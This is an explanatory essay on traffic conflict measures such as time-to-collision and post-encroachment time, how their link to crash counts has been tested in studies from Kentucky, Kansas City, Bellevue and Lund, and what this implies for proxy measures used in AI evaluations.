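# What traffic conflict measures teach about proxies for AI harm

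## Why near misses are counted, and what it takes to validate them

A traffic conflict is an event in which two road users would collide unless one of them took evasive action. Road-safety researchers have counted conflicts since the late 1960s, when staff at General Motors began watching intersections for hard braking and swerving. They count them because most places on a road network have too few crashes to judge their safety by. Researchers call a conflict count a surrogate measure, meaning a non-crash event or quantity used to estimate crash risk. A more general word is proxy, which means anything measured in place of the harm one cares about.

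Proxies are common where harm is slow to arrive or hard to see. Doctors have judged heart drugs by electrocardiograms, and AI developers judge how dangerous a model is partly by its answers to test questions. Researchers have checked traffic conflicts unusually often for a proxy. For half a century they have compared near-miss counts with crash records, with very mixed results, and have argued at length about what would make the comparison fair.

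### Why crash counts serve badly at a single site

In the 2000s the United States had over six million police-reported crashes and about 43,000 road deaths a year, but very few crashes happened at any one intersection. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) cites a group of 84 intersections without traffic signals that averaged about 4 crashes a year each.

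Counts that small vary a lot by chance. Yearly crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events, whose variance equals its mean. An intersection with a true rate of 4 crashes a year would average 12 in three years, with a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5. So even if all 84 intersections were equally dangerous, their three-year totals would mostly fall between 5 and 19. Narrowing that range to within 20 percent of the mean takes about 100 crashes, or 25 years at this rate, and few roads stay the same for that long.

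An engineer therefore wants to know the expected number of crashes, which is the average that would emerge if present conditions continued indefinitely. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models* defines the safety of a road facility as the number of crashes of each type expected there per unit of time. Nobody can observe this number directly, so the crash count is also a somewhat indirect measure, as Johnsson (2020) points out in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University in Sweden. Crash counts and conflict counts are both ways to estimate the expected number of crashes, and it is an open question which works better at any given site.

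Chance also misleads anyone who picks the worst sites for repair. FHWA gives the example of an agency whose 84 intersections all have the same true rate of 4.0 crashes a year. After three years, about eight of them will have had 16 or more crashes by bad luck, which looks like a rate of at least 5.3. If the agency pays a consultant to apply a treatment that does nothing to those eight, they will still average 4.0 over the next three years, and the consultant can claim a fall of a quarter or more. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and they can correct for it by blending each site's count with the average for similar sites. Correcting the estimate does not recover money the agency has already spent on the wrong intersections.

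Police records also miss many crashes. The *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, commissioned by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and completed in 2010, collected details of 2,299 crashes. After weighting, it estimated that about 30 percent of crashes went unreported, most of which damaged only property. Johnsson notes that the unreported share varies with the severity of the crash and with who was involved, and that crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists are especially likely to go unreported. This variation can distort comparisons between sites, whereas a constant share would have little effect on them.

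Crash data comes late, because an engineer can't act on it until someone has crashed and reported it and the location has been entered on a map. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) notes that misjudged gaps or blocked sightlines at an intersection can persist for years before there are enough crashes to stand out. Researchers at Lund University, where a group has worked on conflict methods since 1970, call it unethical to wait for accidents as a routine part of safety work.

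### Measuring how near a miss was

*Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, points out that the definition of a conflict is awkwardly counterfactual. A conflict is a non-crash that would have been a crash had something gone differently, and the observer has to decide how close it came to being one. Several formulas quantify that closeness.

Time-to-collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972, is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. For one car following another in the same lane,

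TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

where the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. TTC exists only while the two are on a collision course. It changes from moment to moment, falling as the cars draw together and rising again once somebody brakes, so researchers often take its minimum over the whole encounter.

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it:

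PET = arrival time of the second road user − departure time of the first

If a turning car clears the oncoming lane and another car reaches the same patch of road 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. The calculation involves no prediction, and the two cars need not have been on a collision course.

A third quantity is the required deceleration, or deceleration rate to avoid a crash. It is the gentlest constant braking that would keep the follower from hitting the leader, on the assumption that the leader holds its speed:

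required deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) is 15 metres behind another travelling at 10 m/s. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 15 ÷ 5 = 3 seconds. The required deceleration is 5² ÷ (2 × 15), or about 0.8 m/s², which is light braking. If the driver looks away for one second before braking, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and the required deceleration rises to 1.25 m/s².

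If the follower is instead 45 metres back and closing at 15 m/s, TTC is again 3 seconds, but the required deceleration triples to 2.5 m/s². Two encounters with the same TTC can therefore make quite different demands on the driver and would end in quite different collisions. Some researchers object to using TTC to gauge severity because it does not include speed, and PET has the same omission. After reviewing 56 sources, Salah and colleagues conclude that no single surrogate measure is valid everywhere. Simple TTC suits cars travelling in line, while PET suits crossing traffic and pedestrians but is available only after the encounter is over, too late for a system meant to intervene.

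To turn any of these numbers into a count, someone also has to choose a cut-off TTC or PET below which an encounter qualifies as a conflict, and that choice matters a great deal.

### From a conflict count to a crash estimate

The equation that links the two kinds of event is short. Davis and colleagues credit it to Ezra Hauer, in a paper of 1982:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

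The crash-to-conflict ratio is the expected number of crashes per conflict of a given type, or, put differently, the probability that a given opportunity for a crash becomes one. It is very small, often one in many thousands. (There is another route, which extrapolates from the most extreme near misses and needs no ratio.)

Under Hauer's equation, the correlation between conflicts and crashes across a set of sites can be low even when the conflict numbers and the ratio are both known perfectly, so a low correlation doesn't show that conflicts are a poor surrogate. Early researchers mostly ignored the equation's structure. They plotted conflicts against crashes, computed a correlation coefficient, and concluded that conflicts were a poor surrogate if it was low.

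Suppose the expected number of crashes is exactly one per 10,000 conflicts at every intersection, and observers count every conflict without error. The average site has 40,000 conflicts a year, and so 4 expected crashes, with a standard deviation across sites of 10,000 conflicts, or one expected crash. The variance in expected crashes across sites is then 1, while Poisson chance adds a variance of 4 to any single year's crash counts. Conflicts can therefore account for only one fifth of the total variance, and their correlation with one year's crashes is √(1/5), about 0.45. With ten years of crash records, the correlation rises to √(100/140), about 0.85, even though the conflict measure is the same, because chance accounts for a smaller share of the variance in crash counts.

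Hauer and Garder (1986) argued in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* that a surrogate measure exists to estimate the expected number of crashes, so it should be judged by whether its estimates are right on average and how large their variance is. The same standard applies to every rival method, including the crash record itself.

The arithmetic is worth following, because it shows where a conflict study gains and where it loses. The crash estimate is a product of two uncertain numbers. If relative error means the standard deviation divided by the mean, then for modest errors

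(relative error of crash estimate)² ≈ (relative error of conflict number)² + (relative error of ratio)²

Suppose that a site's yearly conflicts can be estimated to within 10 percent from some days of observation, and that the ratio of crashes to conflicts varies by 30 percent from site to site. The squared errors add up to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the crash estimate has a relative error of about 32 percent. A crash count with an expected value of m has a relative error of 1/√m, so matching that precision takes ten expected crashes. At a junction with 20 crashes a year, police records would include that many in six months, and a conflict study is hardly worth doing. At a junction with one crash a year, it would take a decade. More days of observation would barely help at either junction, because nine tenths of the squared error comes from the ratio.

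So the method depends on a ratio that people can estimate precisely and that stays stable across places and times, a point Davis and colleagues attribute to Hauer and Garder. But the ratio may not be stable. If severe conflicts lead to crashes more often than mild ones, the ratio for a count that combines them will vary with the mix. In *Collision Surrogates*, a talk at a Virginia Tech symposium, Campbell (2008) listed the equation with one fixed constant as an unresolved issue and marked it "probably too simple".

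### Five tests for a surrogate measure

Before a conflict measure can be validated, two people measuring the same traffic have to get the same answer. Trained observers can estimate speeds and distances adequately, but they work in real time and can sort events into only a few grades of severity. Software applies its rules consistently, but its output depends on the camera's height and resolution, the calibration and the weather. Johnsson analysed three weeks of video from 26 signalised intersections in seven European countries and found that the critical events picked by human observers and those picked by computer were not comparable, which ruled out the long-term analysis the project had planned. A tracking system can also do well on the usual benchmarks for detecting vehicles and still produce paths too jumpy to infer conflicts from, a problem that Salah and colleagues discuss in much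 of their review.

Process validity is the extent to which near misses and crashes arise through the same causal steps. Researchers have understood conflicts in two ways. In the first, a conflict is a dangerous situation that comes before evasive action. The action then succeeds or fails, so every crash between two road users is first a conflict. In the second, a conflict is an evasive action that worked, so no conflict ever becomes a crash. If the second view is right, every crash may involve some factor that is absent from every near miss, and counting near misses would never reveal it.

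Davis and colleagues make the matter precise with a small causal model. Background conditions (speeds, gap, reaction time) and an evasive action (how hard the driver brakes) together determine the outcome. For each set of conditions there is a minimum evasive action that prevents the crash, as 0.8 m/s² did for the car in the example. Group the conditions by that minimum, and

P(crash) = sum over groups of P(group) × P(driver does less than the group's minimum)

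A crash can therefore result from a mild situation if the driver is looking at a phone and does nothing. On this account, the crash-to-conflict ratio depends on how drivers respond as well as on the road, and it will change if their responses do. The model also implies that any measure based on detecting evasive action is incomplete, since a count of hard braking, for example, leaves out drivers who never braked.

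Establishing a shared mechanism takes detailed crash investigation, which is expensive. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have mainly examined validity through statistical association instead. Association in the data at hand is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ratio fitted to fifty intersections will naturally describe those fifty. Predictive validity is how well the measure estimates crashes that were not used to calibrate it, ideally at new sites. Few studies test this, or even attempt the easier comparison. Johnsson reviewed 239 publications from before 2016 and found five that tried to validate measures based on time to collision (TTC), seven for post-encroachment time (PET), and none for deceleration. A later review of 386 intersection studies, *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* (Arun, Haque and colleagues,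 2021), also lists the scarcity of validation among the field's critical gaps.

A measure can predict crashes at new sites and still be of little use if it only reflects how busy those sites are. Busy intersections have more crashes and more conflicts than quiet ones simply because more vehicles meet there. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, and it can be measured in vehicles, miles or meetings between road users. In a survey of how researchers define risk to pedestrians, FHWA found general agreement that risk is crashes divided by exposure. Beyond reflecting exposure, a conflict count should add information about how dangerous each meeting was.

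Whether conflict counts add information beyond traffic counts depends on the cut-off used to define a conflict. If every encounter with a TTC under ten seconds qualified, the conflict count would be little more than a traffic count, and it would correlate with crashes for that reason alone. At the European intersections, Johnsson found a significant relationship between the number of meetings and the number of critical events identified by TTC and PET, and suspected that this explained part of the measures' apparent usefulness. A fair test estimates crashes from traffic counts alone, then checks whether adding conflicts improves the estimate. Conflict studies need to pass this test because traffic counts are cheap to collect.

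Treatment response is the most demanding requirement, and often the one that matters in practice, because agencies count conflicts largely to learn whether a change to the road has worked. Suppose a city adds a protected left-turn signal and conflicts fall by half. Crashes also fall by half only if the signal does not change the ratio of crashes to conflicts, and a treatment can easily change that ratio. A grippier road surface, for example, might let more cars stop in time without reducing the number on collision courses, so crashes would fall but conflicts would not. The direct check is to measure a treatment's effect on both conflicts and crashes in before-and-after studies and compare the sizes of the two effects.

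Medicine has studied this problem for longer. A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for an outcome such as death. In 1989 Ross Prentice, an American biostatistician, proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for no treatment effect on the true outcome. *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) restates this with two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) and its effect on the true outcome (β), which must be either both zero or both nonzero. Prentice's working criteria require that the treatment affect both the surrogate and the outcome, that the surrogate predict the outcome, and that the surrogate capture the treatment's full effect, so that once the surrogate is known,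 knowing who got the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome.

Prentice himself thought the last condition too strict for real cases, but ignoring it can lead to deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), begun in the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. They then randomised only the patients in whom the suppression had worked. Of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

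Irregular heartbeats correlated well with death, but that did not make them a reliable surrogate, because the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of irregular heartbeats did not measure. Molenberghs and colleagues add that a single trial cannot show whether a surrogate is sound. The ratio β/α might be different for the next drug, so they recommend pooling many trials and measuring how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome across all of them. The equivalent on the roads would be to record both conflicts and crashes before and after each of a range of treatments at many sites.

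People who evaluate AI models use proxies for much the same reasons as road engineers. An evaluation scores a model's answers to a set of questions, or its behaviour in a staged test, because the harm itself may be rare (one conversation in a very large number), unobserved (the developer seldom learns what a user did with the advice) or unacceptable to wait for, as with help in making a biological weapon. The score corresponds to the conflict count, and exposure is the number of queries people send to the model. A ratio also relates the score to the harm, but usually nobody has estimated it. An engineer who doubts a conflict count can compare it with police crash records, though these are incomplete, whereas no such records exist for many of the harms that AI evaluations are about.

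## Observers at intersections in Kentucky and Kansas City

In 1967 two General Motors researchers, Perkins and Harris, wrote the first formal procedure for counting traffic conflicts. An observer recorded a conflict whenever a driver braked or swerved to avoid a collision, which in practice meant watching for brake lights and sudden lane changes. The observer counted for 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes writing up the results and moving to the opposite side of the intersection. A ten-hour day therefore produced two and a half hours of data for each approach.

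Observers can easily agree on brake lights. When Kentucky's highway department tried the method in 1977, pairs of observers counted the same traffic in 15-minute periods, and their counts correlated at 0.86 at one intersection and 0.87 at another. But drivers brake for many reasons. In *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety*, Zegeer and Deen sorted over 5,700 conflicts from four Kentucky intersections with signals. Congestion and backed-up traffic accounted for 53 percent of the conflicts, and left turns across oncoming traffic accounted for 1.3 percent.

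In the first comparisons with crash records, conflicts were mostly a poor predictor of crashes. Oppe (1977) reviewed these comparisons in *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, written for SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute. Three studies that used the General Motors definition, one of them covering 392 intersections, found correlations between conflicts and crashes of 0.45 to 0.48, so conflicts accounted for less than a quarter of the variance in crashes. Another study of 922 locations that also included several measures of traffic density still explained less than 30 percent of the variance. A few much higher figures came from tiny samples. An American team got a correlation of 0.80 from six pairs of numbers after dropping rear-end conflicts. A British researcher who counted only serious conflicts got a rank correlation of 0.93 from six measurements at a single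 intersection.

Some researchers had been reassured by correlations that differed significantly from zero. Oppe argued that a measure meant to replace the crash count should instead be judged by how close the correlation was to one.

### How well crashes predict crashes

A correlation of one is not possible, however, because one year's crash counts only partly predict the next year's. Zegeer and Deen compared crashes in consecutive years at 60 intersections in central Kentucky and found a correlation of 0.64. The intersections averaged 11.1 crashes a year, and a forecast from the previous year's count had a 95 percent margin of error of plus or minus 10.9 crashes. At 170 short stretches of rural road, the correlation was 0.59. In the published version, Zegeer and Deen describe these correlations as high in the abstract but as "only" 0.64 and 0.59 in the text. Oppe cites records from 240 intersections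 in Washington State, where the correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.69 for different pairs of years.

Oppe concluded that conflicts were unlikely to correlate with a year's crashes at much above 0.65, since they could hardly predict crashes better than crashes do. That ceiling is a little too low. The usual formula for correlations between noisy measurements is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of crash counts) × √(reliability of conflict counts)

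where reliability means the correlation between two repeat measurements of the same thing. If Kentucky's year-to-year figure of 0.64 is the reliability of its crash counts, a flawless surrogate would correlate with one year's crashes at √0.64, or 0.80.

In Oppe's worked example of this formula, crash counts have a reliability of 0.50, and serious conflicts have a true correlation of 0.80 with the expected number of crashes. If the conflict counts have a reliability of 0.90, their correlation with a year's crashes is 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the previous year's crashes. If their reliability is only 0.70, the correlation drops to 0.47, and the previous year's crashes are the better predictor. Longer observation makes a conflict count more reliable, so the better method at a given site depends partly on how many days the observers stay.

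The early results look slightly better after allowing for noise in the crash records. If those records were about as noisy as Kentucky's, an observed correlation of 0.46 between conflicts and recorded crashes implies a correlation of about 0.58 between conflicts and the expected number of crashes. Conflicts would then account for about a third of the real differences between sites instead of a fifth, which is still a weak basis for a repair programme.

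Crash records could also direct a repair programme to places that didn't need repair. A 1973 Kentucky study followed up 208 locations that the state had labelled hazardous because of their crash counts. Field inspectors found nothing to fix at 99 of them, and crashes at those locations fell back to normal the next year.

### The Kansas City study

The Midwest Research Institute, a contractor in Kansas City, ran the most thorough test of the observers' method. The results appeared in the Federal Highway Administration report *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985). In the summer of 1982, observers watched 46 intersections in the Kansas City area for four days each, Monday to Thursday, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. Twenty-six intersections had signals, 12 with high traffic (over 25,000 vehicles a day) and 14 with medium traffic (10,000 to 25,000). The other 20 had no signals,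 10 with medium traffic and 10 with low traffic (2,500 to 10,000).

The definition was stricter than General Motors'. In a conflict, one road user had to do something unusual that put a second in danger of a collision unless the second took evasive action. The observers sorted conflicts into 12 types by the manoeuvre that started them, such as slowing in front of a follower or turning left across an oncoming car. There was also a category for severe conflicts, with a time to collision (TTC) under 1.5 seconds, but an earlier project had found these so rare in the United States that the team saw little hope of relating them to crashes.

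Police records for 1979 to 1981 listed 1,292 crashes at the 46 intersections. To match them with conflicts, the researchers excluded crashes that involved a single vehicle or a pedestrian, followed from another incident, or happened on wet or icy roads, which left 893. They then excluded crashes that happened at night, on Fridays or on weekends, and those that fit none of the 12 types. That left 319, or about seven per intersection in three years. The observers had seen 64,210 conflicts of the matching kind in four days.

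For each intersection, the team scaled the daily conflict count up to three years of Monday-to-Thursday daytimes and divided the number of crashes by the result. One busy intersection with signals had 55.5 left-turn conflicts a day, or about 34,700 in three years. It had 18 left-turn crashes, which is about 520 per million conflicts. The researchers had enough data to average these ratios for eight combinations of conflict type and intersection class. The table shows the averages, how much the ratio varied between intersections (its standard deviation as a percentage of its mean), and how well crashes correlated with conflicts and with traffic volume. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 10 percent level.

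| Conflict type and intersection class | Crashes per million conflicts | Variation between sites | Correlation with conflicts | Correlation with volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, signals, high volume | 1.4 | 105% | 0.56* | −0.01 |
| Same direction, signals, medium volume | 2.7 | 139% | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Opposing left turn, signals, high volume | 671 | 149% | 0.59* | −0.25 |
| Opposing left turn, signals, medium volume | 185 | 101% | 0.25 | 0.48* |
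| Opposing left turn, no signals, medium volume | 212 | 138% | −0.28 | 0.70* |
| Left turn with a follower behind, no signals, medium volume | 15 | 212% | 0.23 | 0.68* |
| Through cross traffic, no signals, medium volume | 735 | 148% | 0.01 | 0.48* |
| Through cross traffic, no signals, low volume | 489 | 62% | 0.52* | 0.72* |

Hauer's method depends on a stable ratio, and Oppe had already criticised Hauer for assuming the same ratio at every intersection. Some of the variation in the table comes from chance in the crash counts. Cross-traffic crashes at the low-volume intersections averaged just over three per site, so chance alone would make the ratio vary by about 55 percent. The observed variation was hardly more, at 62 percent, so a constant ratio is quite believable there. Left-turn crashes at the busiest signals averaged six per site, so chance should produce variation of about 40 percent,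 but the ratio varied by 149 percent. One of those intersections had 29 left-turn conflicts a day and no left-turn crashes in three years. It had left-turn lanes on every approach, while the site with the most left-turn crashes (25) had no left-turn lanes.

Because the ratios vary so much between sites, the average depends on the method used. The researchers averaged the separate ratios of the sites with the busiest signals and got 671 left-turn crashes per million left-turn conflicts. Dividing all 73 left-turn crashes at those sites by all the left-turn conflicts there gives 442 per million, a third lower.

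### Why a single total misleads

The ratios differ by a factor of several hundred between types, and the most common conflicts are the least dangerous. A busy intersection with signals averaged about 990 same-direction conflicts a day, most of them behind a slowing vehicle, and 22 left-turn conflicts. The 12 intersections of this class had 12 same-direction crashes and 73 left-turn crashes over three years. Left turns accounted for about 2 percent of the conflicts of these two types and 86 percent of the crashes.

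Suppose a new signal at such an intersection halves the left-turn conflicts and changes nothing else. The combined count falls from 1,012 a day to 1,001, a 1 percent change that no observer would notice, but if the ratios hold, crashes of the two kinds fall by 43 percent. A slight increase in queueing would turn the fall in conflicts into a rise. This probably explains some of the weak early correlations, since the General Motors definition counted a lot of braking in queues.

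Counting each type separately solves this problem, but some types are too rare to count easily. At an intersection with signals, cars on crossing roads conflict only if somebody runs a red light, which observers rarely saw. In four days at 26 intersections, they recorded 14 conflicts with through traffic crossing from the right. Yet collisions between through vehicles on crossing roads accounted for 89 of the 244 usable crashes at signals. The team estimated the ratio at very roughly 10,000 crashes per million conflicts, but dropped the category because an observer would need about a week to see one such conflict from the right. They suggested counting red-light violations instead.

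Counting the conflicts most likely to end in a crash was therefore almost as impractical as counting crashes. All four fatal crashes in the three years of records were right-angle collisions with neither vehicle turning. The eight combinations that received a ratio cover 206 of the original 1,292 crashes.

### Why the researchers rejected correlation

Crashes correlated significantly with conflicts in three of the eight categories, and with traffic volume in five. This seems to count against using conflicts, since traffic volume is much cheaper to measure. The researchers, who had Hauer as a consultant, replied with his argument that a surrogate should be judged by the accuracy and variance of its crash estimates, not by correlation.

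The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why traffic volume predicted crashes better than conflicts did, because chance in the crash records weakens both predictors equally. Small samples might explain it, since each category had only 9 to 14 intersections and a few unusual ones could have reversed the order. A simpler explanation for same-direction conflicts is that they occurred at nearly the same rate in all four classes of intersection, between 45 and 50 per thousand vehicles, so counting them was close to counting traffic. Left-turn conflicts varied more, from about 3 to 7 per thousand vehicles, and at the busiest signals they correlated with left-turn crashes while volume did not.

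Zegeer and Deen argued that conflict counts measure more than traffic volume, because volume explained only 37 percent of the variation in Kentucky's conflicts. But they were comparing 15-minute periods at the same intersection. An agency choosing which intersections to repair needs to know whether conflict counts distinguish between intersections, and the Kansas City comparison is more relevant to that question.

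### The check at eight intersections

To test the ratios on new cases, the researchers picked two intersections at random from each class, recalculated the ratios without them, and used the new ratios to estimate yearly crashes at those eight sites. For comparison, they also used each site's average yearly crashes from 1979 to 1981 as an estimate. They checked both sets of estimates against the 1982 crash records, which neither method had used, although the conflicts were counted that summer.

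Conflicts predicted a total of 18.20 crashes and crash history predicted 19.64, compared with the 20 that occurred. The Federal Highway Administration report concludes that conflicts of certain types are good surrogates, "nearly as accurate, and just as precise" as past crashes.

Large errors at individual intersections cancel in the totals. At Holmes and 75th Street, conflicts predicted 3.88 left-turn crashes and there were 9. At Troost and 75th, they predicted 6.51 and there were 2. The combined prediction of 10.39 is close to the 11 observed, but an agency with money to repair only one intersection would have chosen the wrong one if it had relied on conflicts. Crash history predicted 8.33 crashes at Holmes and 3.33 at Troost, which puts the two in the right order.

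Across all 16 combinations of site and conflict type, the absolute errors of the conflict estimates added up to 21.2 crashes, compared with 12.3 for the estimates from crash history. Crash history was closer in nine cases, conflicts were closer in six, and one was a tie. A forecast that used no conflict data and gave each site the average crash rate of the other sites in its class would have had a total error of 19.2. It would also have predicted only 10 crashes in total, half the true number, so the conflict data did help. But they helped mainly in predicting the overall number of crashes, and there is little evidence here that they could be used to distinguish a dangerous site from a safe one of the same class.

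The claim about precision is weaker still. A statistical test found no significant difference in relative error between the two methods, but with only 13 usable pairs it could have missed a large one. The way the errors were calculated also favoured conflicts. For the conflict estimates, the researchers used the uncertainty in the average ratio for the class, which shrinks as more sites are averaged, even though an individual site's ratio can be far from that average. In the report's worked example, same-direction crashes at Holmes and 75th, the stated relative error is 44 percent, but allowing for variation in the ratio between sites raises it to nearly 130 percent. For crash history, they used the spread of single years, although the estimate was a three-year average and should vary less.

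### Combining the two estimates

An agency with both kinds of data need not choose between them. The report gives a standard rule that weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

combined estimate = (conflict estimate ÷ its variance + history estimate ÷ its variance) ÷ (1 ÷ conflict variance + 1 ÷ history variance)

For left turns at Holmes and 75th, the estimate from conflicts was 3.88, with a variance of 12.5, and the estimate from crash history was 8.33, with a variance of 2.34. The rule gives the history estimate about five times as much weight, which produces a combined estimate of 7.63. Its variance is 1.97, lower than that of either estimate alone. At Troost and 75th, the combined estimate is 3.88. The combined estimates are far closer to the actual counts of 9 and 2 than the estimates from conflicts alone, but the estimates from crash history alone were closer still.

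The rule works only if the variances are right, and they were wrong at the quietest sites. Three of the 16 cases had no crashes in the three earlier years, so the researchers computed a history estimate of zero with a variance of zero. That variance implies certainty that no crash will ever happen there, so the rule gave the conflicts no weight and returned zero. Yet these are the sites where one would want a conflict study. The remedy is to borrow some variance from similar sites, as the usual correction for regression to the mean does.

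### When a treatment changes both counts

Researchers in Kentucky also counted conflicts before and after changes to intersections, and these results look much better than the correlations. Where engineers added a separate signal phase for left turns, left-turn conflicts in the peak hours fell by 81 percent and left-turn crashes by 85 percent. A second change extended the green light when a fast vehicle was close to the intersection, so its driver did not have to choose between braking hard and running the light. Related conflicts fell by 62 percent and total crashes by 54 percent.

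The conflict and crash percentages come from different sets of intersections, however. For the left-turn phase, observers counted conflicts at three intersections, while the crash figure covers 24. For the green extension, they counted conflicts at two intersections, and the crash figure covers three. They spent one day at one site and two days at the other, both before and after the change. Nobody could check whether the sites with the largest fall in conflicts also had the largest fall in crashes, and that check is needed to show that the effect on conflicts predicts the effect on crashes.

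Regression to the mean could also have exaggerated the fall in crashes, since Zegeer and Deen mention no untreated comparison sites. Suppose bad luck had made the crash counts before treatment 50 percent too high. The left-turn phase would then have reduced crashes by about 78 percent instead of 85, a small difference. The green extension would have reduced them by 31 percent instead of 54, which is only half the fall in conflicts.

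The left-turn result is therefore the more reliable of the two, but it is also an easy case. A separate phase removes nearly all encounters between turning and oncoming cars, so there can be few conflicts or crashes, whatever the ratio between them. The result is weak evidence about treatments that leave the encounters in place but change how dangerous they are. In a third Kentucky study, raised pavement markers at five places where a freeway lane ended cut erratic manoeuvres by 27 percent but left the rate of braking unchanged, so whether the markers appeared to work depended on which surrogate was used.

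Four decades later the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), which American state transport departments sponsor, returned to the problem with a guide to judging treatments without crash data (NCHRP Research Report 1069). A longer report, *Estimating Effectiveness of Safety Treatments in the Absence of Crash Data* (National Research Council, 2023, Web-Only Document 369), describes the research behind the guide. The research included a trial in Bellevue, Washington, of signals that give pedestrians a head start of three to seven seconds before cars get a green light. Software found conflicts in video from 20 intersections, using a threshold of 1.5 seconds for TTC or post-encroachment time (PET). The researchers compared 40 crossings that got the head start with 26 that did not.

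The trial was inconclusive for pedestrians, whom the head start was meant to help. Their conflicts rose from 15 to 18 at the treated crossings, but they also rose at the comparison crossings, and adjusting for that gave an estimated fall of 12 percent, with a standard error of 34 percentage points. Rear-end conflicts between vehicles were far more common, and their estimated fall was 31 percent, with a standard error of 4 points. Nearly all of that fall also comes from a rise at the comparison crossings, where rear-end conflicts increased by 37 percent. At the treated crossings they fell by only 5 percent, from 809 to 772. The comparison crossings are an unreliable guide to what would have happened without the head start, because many were at the same intersections as treated ones and six had a different change to their signals.

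The researchers then converted the fall in conflicts into a fall in crashes. They borrowed an equation from another study, in which crashes rise with conflicts raised to the power 0.307:

0.69^0.307 ≈ 0.89

This equation predicts only an 11 percent fall in crashes from a 31 percent fall in conflicts. That is close to the 13 percent fall found in a crash study of 105 treated sites in Chicago, New York and Charlotte. But the borrowed equation came from simulated conflicts, and a second one, fitted to video of all vehicle conflicts, predicts a 24 percent fall in crashes from the same fall in conflicts. The crash study also covered crashes of all types and gave no separate figure for rear-end crashes. The agreement is encouraging, but without the crash study a reader could not have known whether to trust the 11 percent estimate or the 24 percent one.

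The estimated benefit also shrank as the researchers restricted the count to more extreme conflicts, taking into account the speed change a collision would have caused. It fell from 31 percent for all rear-end conflicts to 17, 14 and finally 9 percent, the last with a standard error of 16. If the trend is real, the head start mostly prevented mild conflicts, and the full count exaggerated its effect on crashes. The researchers compared conflicts with local crash records at ten of the intersections. Rear-end crashes had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.80 with extreme rear-end conflicts and 0.59 with all rear-end conflicts. The researchers advised against using the resulting equations to estimate treatment effects because ten sites were too few.

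A second trial, at 22 intersections near Salt Lake City, used vehicle detectors in the road instead of cameras. Crash records there showed fewer same-direction crashes where more vehicles arrived on a green light. Several versions of TTC, calculated from detectors at the stop line, showed inconsistent trends with both traffic volume and arrivals on green.

Porter, Kersavage and colleagues, who carried out the NCHRP project, warn in their presentation of it against assuming that a surrogate indicates even relative safety before its link to crashes is established. Their *Implementation Memo for NCHRP Project 17-86 Research Findings and Products* describes the practice as still at an early stage and proposes a rating system for such links, like the star ratings American engineers already use for crash-based estimates of a treatment's effect.

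## The Swedish technique: defining which near misses are serious

The Kansas City team gave up on severe conflicts because its observers hardly ever saw one. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden had already built a method around them. Hydén, Gaarder and Linderholm wrote in 1982 that the group had held the same basic hypothesis since 1974, that there is a distinct relation between crashes and conflicts of a certain seriousness. Once researchers know that relation, they should be able to estimate crash risk from a conflict study, with a known uncertainty. But observers first need a rule for deciding which conflicts are serious.

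### Speed, time and room to brake

The rule appears in the group's manual for observers, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* by Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018). A conflict requires a collision course. The observer notes who first brakes or swerves, and estimates that person's speed and distance from the collision point at that moment. These give the conflicting speed and the time to accident:

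time to accident = distance to the collision point ÷ conflicting speed

Time to accident is the time-to-collision (TTC) at the instant evasive action begins. Software usually records the minimum TTC instead, because finding the lowest number in a series is easier than finding the moment when a driver reacted. The two can differ a lot because TTC may keep falling after the driver starts to brake, so the minimum depends on both when the driver braked and how well.

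In the original technique, a conflict was serious if the time to accident was under 1.5 seconds, whatever the speed. The trouble with a fixed limit is that fast vehicles need more time to stop. For a driver who must stop before the collision point, the formula for required deceleration becomes

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = speed ÷ (2 × time to accident)

For a given time to accident, a driver going four times as fast must brake four times as hard. The Lund group therefore replaced the fixed limit with one that rises with speed, following a curve based on how quickly a car can stop on dry asphalt.

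Suppose a driver travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) starts to brake 30 metres from the collision point. The time to accident is about 1.4 seconds, and stopping in time requires a deceleration of 22.2² ÷ (2 × 30), or 8.2 m/s². That is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, so the conflict is serious. Another driver, travelling at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), starts to brake 8 metres from the collision point. The time to accident is again about 1.4 seconds, but a deceleration of 1.9 m/s² is enough, so the conflict is not serious. The old limit would have classed both as serious.

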